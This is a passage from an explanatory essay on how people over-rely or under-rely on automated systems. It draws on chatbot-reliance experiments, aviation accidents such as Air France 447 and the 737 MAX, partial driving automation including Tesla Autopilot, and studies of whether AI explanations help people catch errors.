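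In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, confidently and with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident (77%) than people working alone (65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

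Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does one task while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's effect, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. Correct answers raised accuracy by more than that, so people with the chatbot averaged about 51%, slightly better than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. If they had followed it the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have helped them on average as long as it was right more than about 36%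 of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational and may even be the best policy when the system is more accurate than the person. The experiments also can't show what people were thinking, so people count as having surrendered whether they copied the answer or studied the chatbot's justification and found it convincing.

The other two experiments tested what makes people more careful. A 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, 92% against 88%, so they were better at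 telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because these participants got both money and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. People rarely get such immediate feedback outside the laboratory.

In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot into error. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with pictures of faces. The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half made by AI, and asked which were which. Each face came with guidance attributed to either humans or AI. The guidance was right only half of the time, so people would have lost nothing by ignoring it. Among those who believed it came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones.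 Among those who believed it came from humans, general trust in other people made no difference. The researchers did not assign anyone's attitudes, so people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect how well they judge faces. The result still fits the Wharton finding, and both suggest that people's general opinion of AI affects how they treat a particular piece of advice, even when that advice is worthless.

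### Whether warnings help

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed the disease according to which colour was more common. An AI system labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples without it.

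In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the same system. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples it mislabelled, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy. The first two descriptions mean the same thing, so the results suggest that wording matters, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Only the students who read that 20% were wrong did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

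A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also seemed to work in the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online. Error rates on the mislabelled samples were about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the test with 243 new participants, the rates were 32% and 35%, which was not a significant difference. A new comparison group, working without AI, made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so the warning had hardly reduced the harm the system did while it was in use.

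The warning did seem to help afterwards. Once the AI was off, people who had used it without a warning still got 24% of these samples wrong, significantly more than the 6% among people who had never used it. They had apparently got into the habit of making the AI's mistake. People who had seen the warning got 15% wrong, which did not differ significantly from either group.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Their trust was therefore fairly well calibrated to the system's overall reliability, but they still followed it in many cases where it was wrong. A person who knows how often a system fails still does not know which of its answers are wrong. To use that knowledge, these participants would have had to look more carefully at the samples with a narrow majority,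 which unaided people could classify almost perfectly.

Explaining the advice does not reliably solve the problem either. In one comparison in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also rely on machines too little, which worried many psychologists a decade ago. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on the predictions of either a statistical model or a human forecaster, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make predictions, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

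Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported nearly the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to estimate a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. They measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the gap between it and their first guess. Someone who guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experts in national security were an exception. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

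The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's mostly had no record of the algorithm's errors. If people lose confidence in a machine only when they see it fail, they will keep trusting one whose failures are hidden. This may explain why the physicians kept following the heart-sound system. It also means people can rely too much on a system that makes subtle mistakes and too little on a better one whose mistakes are obvious.

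Under-reliance seems to be common among professionals. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes physicians who often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that agree with what they already believed. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the chatbot GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Distrust may not be the whole reason, because some physicians may not have known how to put a case to a chatbot.

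Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while creative tasks tended to show gains. The results also depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can often recognise the AI's mistakes, but people who are bad at it may replace its right answers with their own wrong ones.

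The heart-sound trial shows both effects in the same physicians. When the AI was right 90% of the time, they overruled some of its good advice, and their final decisions were right 81% of the time. When it was always wrong, they were still right 58% of the time. If the system only ever worked as it did in the first block or failed as it did in the last, adding the physicians would reduce total errors only if it failed in more than about one case in eight. A hospital would hope to withdraw the system long before it failed that often. Tracking results across all its patients, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, might reveal the fault sooner than waiting for individual physicians to notice.

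## Pilots and drivers who must take over

When an autopilot switches itself off over the Atlantic, the pilots have to fly the aircraft at once, often after hours of barely touching the controls. A hospital, by contrast, can withdraw a faulty diagnostic system and let its doctors work without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are badly placed to take over from automation. She wrote mainly about operators monitoring automatic control systems in industrial plants, but also drew examples from aircraft.

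### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge began with a designer who thinks that operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also consider more factors than a person can, and do so faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the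 computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant with a few small adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also forget how a process works if they never use that knowledge. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

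Operators who take over also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Operators have no time for this when they must take over suddenly. The machine has probably failed because something unusual is happening, so they also need more skill than normal. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

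Automation can make a system safer overall even if its operators become worse at handling emergencies. Suppose a factory has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 10% of them, causing ten accidents. If automation cuts the emergencies to 10 but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 30% of them, accidents still fall from ten to three. The ironies concern whether the factory could have prevented those three as well.

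### Losing track of the machine

In 1995, Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, a pilot might see the airspeed falling, understand that the nose is too high, and foresee that the wings will soon lose lift.

People who let a machine do the work tend to lose this awareness and are slow to take back control, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a simulated navigation task in which a computer helped people make decisions and then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to decide for themselves after it failed. They had seen the information but understood it less well. People who had shared the decisions with the computer did better.

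*Mode confusion* is acting as if a machine is in one mode when it is in another. In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, France, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that controlled the rate of descent, so entering the same digits, "33", would have set it to 3,300 feet per minute, several times the intended rate.

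### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight. The sequence of events below comes from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), with times in UTC.

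- **About 2:02.** The captain left the cockpit to rest. The less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying, at 35,000 feet.
- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flying pilot took control and pulled the nose up.
- **2:10:16.** The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. He soon noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend.
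- **2:10:51.** A stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.
- **About 2:11:42.** The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up.
- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall, and the BEA concluded that they never understood they were in one.

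The pilots had some of the information they needed, because the second co-pilot announced that the speed readings were gone and that the flight controls had changed to "alternate law", a backup mode. In the A330's normal mode, computers stop the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but in alternate law they do not. The BEA thought that the flying pilot may not have taken in the change, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

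The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displays showed the crew only a quick succession of messages about the consequences. The aircraft also had no display of its angle of attack. The *flight director*, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times, changing mode as it did so. At times the bars probably indicated that the flying pilot should raise the nose, though the BEA had to reconstruct their position because the recorder did not store it. The BEA thought it likely that he had followed the bars without noticing the change of mode.

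The stall warning was also confusing. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning when the stall was deepest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the trouble.

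The aircraft was in level flight at the start, and the crew still had enough information to keep it safe by holding pitch and thrust roughly constant. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most before the stall disrupted them again. The second co-pilot's instructions to descend were imprecise, but the BEA considered them sufficient for the short term. His colleague lowered the nose in response, but not enough.

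Neither co-pilot had been trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had done their stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, knowing when the warning would come. The flying pilot moved his stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, which kept the aircraft rolling, much as Bainbridge's beginner overshoots the target. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. Many of them had dismissed the stall warning or not used the procedure, but they had been luckier or gentler with the controls. A more typical crew might well have made some of the same mistakes.

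### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 faced an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down when it should have stopped. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could reverse it with switches on the control column, but if the measured angle of attack was still too high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

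MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. According to the Aviation Safety Network, Indonesian investigators found that this made MCAS vulnerable to an error in that sensor, and that neither the flight manuals nor pilot training covered the system. They also found that a repairer had miscalibrated a replacement sensor that was later installed on a Lion Air jet.

The jet flew twice with that sensor, which read about 20 degrees too high. On 28 October 2018 the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, a warning of an imminent stall, and other alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain used two switches to cut power to the tail's motor. When he restored it, the problem returned, so he cut the power again and the crew flew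 on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand. His written report mentioned the speed and altitude alerts, but not the shaking column or the switches.

Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, describes the flight based on preliminary data. The same warnings appeared, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

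This crew could not have known what MCAS was, but they could still have cut the power to the tail, as the previous captain had, because pilots already had a procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, a tail that keeps moving by itself. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and follow this procedure. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail's movement, but not the shaking control column or the conflicting instrument readings that a faulty sensor would also cause. The real crews had to pick out one problem from several, and MCAS kept stopping and starting, so it looked less like a runaway. According to CBS News, a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and found the result "catastrophic".

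Better information only partly helped the next crew. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how a faulty sensor could cause the nose to be pushed down, and told them to use the cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines jet suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them after MCAS had acted twice. But the tail was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and that at high speed the wheel for moving the tail by hand can be very hard to turn. Shortly before the crash, they seem to have restored power to the tail's motor, probably to move the tail themselves. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157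 people on board.

The Ethiopian crash suggests that adding MCAS to the manuals would not have been enough. Knowing about MCAS would have helped the Lion Air crew see that the different warnings could have one cause. But the Ethiopian crew had been told what to do and still ran out of time. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). This reduced the chance that pilots would have to counteract MCAS.

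### Aviation's record, and the recall of 2025

These crashes are exceptions in a very safe industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022 had about a 1 in 13.7 million chance of being killed in an accident or attack. Between 1968 and 1977 the chance was about 1 in 350,000. Cockpits became far more automated over that period, but engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved, so automation explains only part of the improvement.

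Airlines regularly send pilots back to simulators to practise emergencies, and regulators have made the exercises more demanding since Air France 447. American airlines, for example, have had to teach recovery from full stalls since 2019. But the BEA noted that pilots usually know roughly what is coming in a simulator, so the exercises don't reproduce the surprise that disrupts a real crew. Airlines can't easily solve this, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

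Before the crash, incident reporting had been better at revealing problems with the equipment than problems with how crews responded. Airbus, airlines and regulators had exchanged a lot of information about ice in the speed sensors. Air France had started to replace the sensors, and modified its first aircraft the day before the flight left Rio. But pilots' reports of earlier incidents were often too vague to show what crews had done, and nobody had noticed that many crews did not use the procedure meant to keep them safe.

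Certification had a similar weakness. The NTSB compared the MAX crashes with Air France 447 because the crews in both cases could not quickly work out which of many alerts mattered. Regulators had approved both aircraft types on the assumption that pilots would diagnose a failure promptly, without adequate evidence that ordinary crews would manage it. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, took this as proof that the regulations themselves were flawed.

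A more recent failure turned out much better. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air near Tampa. According to the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people received minor injuries.

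Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight controls. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cited industry sources who said the recall would cover some 6,000 jets, more than half of the global A320 fleet. European regulators ordered airlines to modify or replace the affected computers before flying those aircraft again, and most of the work took only days.

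The cause is still in dispute. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the passengers who sued point out that the BEA's notice mentioned a handover between two flight computers, not radiation. The two explanations may be compatible, because corrupted data could have triggered the handover. Either way, the crew could not have foreseen the fault and had hardly any time to react. Their safety depended on the autopilot and on engineers who treated one brief dip as a reason to ground thousands of aircraft.

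### Why partly automated cars ask so much

Unlike pilots, drivers have no co-pilot, no simulator training and usually no checklist. They also have less time. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, whereas a car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 150 metres in five seconds.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

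| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches constantly and steps in whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Rides as a passenger |
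| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Rides as a passenger |

The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for what, and a higher level is not necessarily safer. At Level 4 the person in the car is only a user, but at Level 2 the driver must supervise the car, a job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Steering and braking would keep the driver's attention on the road, but the car does both, and it may not warn the driver before making a mistake.

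Level 3 lets drivers look away from the road, so it has to give them time to take over again. The United Nations rules for such systems require at least ten seconds' notice in most cases. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers in a simulator who were under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers took longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily again after a period of automated driving. Like Bainbridge's operators before a shift, they seem to have needed time to get a feel for what was happening.

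### Looking straight at the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 paper by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, suggests that distraction only partly explains failures at Level 2. The researchers put 106 drivers on a test track in cars that steered and kept their distance almost perfectly. After about half an hour, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag on the road. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer.

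Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it. They crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but failed to foresee what the car would do.

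A test track may exaggerate the effect, because people may assume that researchers wouldn't let them get hurt. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because half an hour of good performance is much less than most owners experience.

Later studies followed people on ordinary roads. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a four-week trial published in 2021. Drivers of a Volvo with Level 2 automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the trial as at the beginning. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. They learned to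 respond before the warnings became more insistent, but they were not necessarily paying more attention to the road between warnings.

The institute also reported in 2024 that insurance and crash records for Nissan and BMW cars showed little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This finding does not show that the systems cause crashes. Separate features such as automatic emergency braking do reduce crashes, and drivers may use Level 2 automation mostly on roads that are already fairly safe.

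### Tesla's record

The largest official study of how such systems fail concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system despite its name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes and analysing 467 in detail. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver should have had time to avoid. In 59 of the crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering. Those 111 crashes look like mode confusion, with drivers thinking the car was still steering.

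The regulator concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update. The regulator opened another investigation into whether the update was enough, partly because it knew of crashes in updated cars.

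These numbers show how drivers fail, but not how often. The agency did not compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, and Tesla collects data from its cars automatically, so it may learn of more crashes than other manufacturers do. Tesla publishes figures in which cars using Autopilot crash much less often than other cars. But people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison is weak evidence of the system's effect.

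A jury in Miami considered one of these crashes in 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

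The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can't always escape liability by pointing out that the driver had agreed to supervise, though one jury's decision does not establish that Autopilot is defective. Benavides was not using or supervising the car and had agreed to nothing, yet she depended on both the driver and the system and could not check either.

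Regulators have also examined what Tesla tells its customers. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that the company had marketed Autopilot misleadingly. Two months later it dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence, after the company stopped using the name in its marketing there. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 federal regulators began investigating that system too, in about 2.9 million cars, after reports that it had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. A name can correct a false belief about who is responsible, but some drivers at Volvo's test track crashed even though they had been told they were responsible.

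### Feedback, monitoring or no supervisor

One remedy is for machines to give people better information. Bainbridge warned that an automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault becomes too large to control. She recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously". Donald Norman's 1990 argument centred on feedback. His example was a China Airlines jumbo jet that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust without alerting the crew. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. Norman pointed out that a human co-pilot would have mentioned the problem long before then.

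The Air France and Lion Air crews would have benefited from a clear message about the faulty sensors. But they already had more alerts than they could handle, so the message would have helped only if it had replaced some of them. This is why the NTSB asked for displays that show pilots which action to take first. In a car, there may be no time for a message, and the automation cannot warn the driver about something it has not detected, such as a rubbish bag on the road.

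Monitoring the driver is a more direct remedy for distraction. Older systems measured whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, which someone can do while reading a phone. Cameras that track the eyes are harder to fool. When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it found 11 poor and only one acceptable. The 59 Autopilot crashes with a hazard in view for five seconds or more suggest that better monitoring would save lives. It might have alerted McGee when he bent down. But it would have done little to help the 21 drivers in Volvo's experiment, because a camera that tracks drivers' eyes can't detect what they expect the car to do.

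The remaining option is to stop relying on a supervisor in the car. Bainbridge thought that if a process can fail within seconds, its designers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they can't, and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build it. Many road hazards develop that fast, so her argument counts against Level 2. It favours either leaving people to drive, with automatic braking as a backup, or removing them from the task. Waymo's crash record is evidence that removing the driver can work in cities.

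Such a system still involves people. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice when a situation is unclear. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that some stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The stopped cars were a nuisance and could have done more harm if they had held up an ambulance, but a stationary car is usually much less dangerous than one whose passenger has a few seconds to take the wheel.

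Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air to wait for advice. Bainbridge used them as an example of a process that cannot be shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Automation can do more of that work, as it did near Tampa, but airlines still need pilots for failures that it can't handle. Those pilots need regular practice flying by hand, including at high altitude and with unreliable instruments, even if most will never face such an emergency.

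## Whether explanations help people rely well

Pilots practise flying by hand so they can cope when the automation goes wrong. A loan officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations rarely gets comparable training. Her bank may instead give her an explanation of each recommendation, in the hope that she will accept the sound ones and catch the faulty ones.

"Explanation" can mean several different things. Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan, and the officer has to decide whether to agree. She might see any of the following:

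| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Readable model | The whole rule: 2 points for a missed payment in the past year, 1 point for debts above 40% of income, refuse at 3 points |
| Later approximation | A second program's estimate that the applicant's debts counted most towards the refusal |
| Counterfactual | With $1,000 less debt, the applicant would have qualified |
| Example | The most similar past borrower, who failed to repay |
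| Stated confidence | An 80% chance that the recommendation is right |
| The AI's own account | A paragraph, written by the AI, about the applicant's irregular income |

Only the readable model shows the officer the rule that produced the recommendation. An approximation imitates a complex model with a simpler one. Common methods, such as LIME and SHAP, vary the facts about the applicant and estimate how much each one affects the output. A counterfactual can correctly identify what would change the result without revealing the rule. A stated confidence gives no reasons, and it helps only if the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%.

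### From explanation to understanding

The usual argument for explanations rests on two claims that are open to doubt: that explanations help people understand how a system reached its output, and that people who understand this can tell when to follow the output.

An approximation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation of a lending model could similarly attribute a rejection to an applicant's postcode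 when the model had used only her income.

Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a result, have a different weakness. Rudin shows two almost identical heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, adds that if a heatmap highlights a shovel, people will naturally think the system recognised a shovel, when it may have responded to a colour or a shape. He still thinks heatmaps and counterfactuals describe part of a system's behaviour correctly. They give people some understanding, though perhaps less than people think they have.

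### Clear models and missed errors

People understand a readable model better, but that may not improve their decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants could see its formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

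In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood something about it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though the model's predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' own. The researchers also included an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

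People who saw the model's formula may have been too absorbed in the numbers to notice how odd the apartment was. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The problem returned in the fourth experiment, but it essentially disappeared for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

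The readable formula did help the researchers, who thought of adding bathrooms because they could see how heavily the model weighted them. Reading a model may therefore be more useful to someone testing it in advance, with time to look for weaknesses, than to someone deciding a single case.

### More acceptance, right or wrong

In most of the earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often, even a meaningless explanation, would have helped them.

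Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review or a short argument for the answer.

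When judging beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted phrases as an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

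The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted the answer more often in both cases. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes there themselves and learned to rely on it less.

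A wrong answer can easily have a plausible explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly classifies the review as positive can highlight the praise, and a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will probably agree.

An explanation is a poor reason to check an automated system less. According to Pedeferri (2021), Ferrario and Loi say in *The Meaning of “Explainability Fosters Trust in AI”* that current explanation methods do not justify doctors monitoring an AI system less closely.

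### When checking is easier than doing the task

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five maze studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong.

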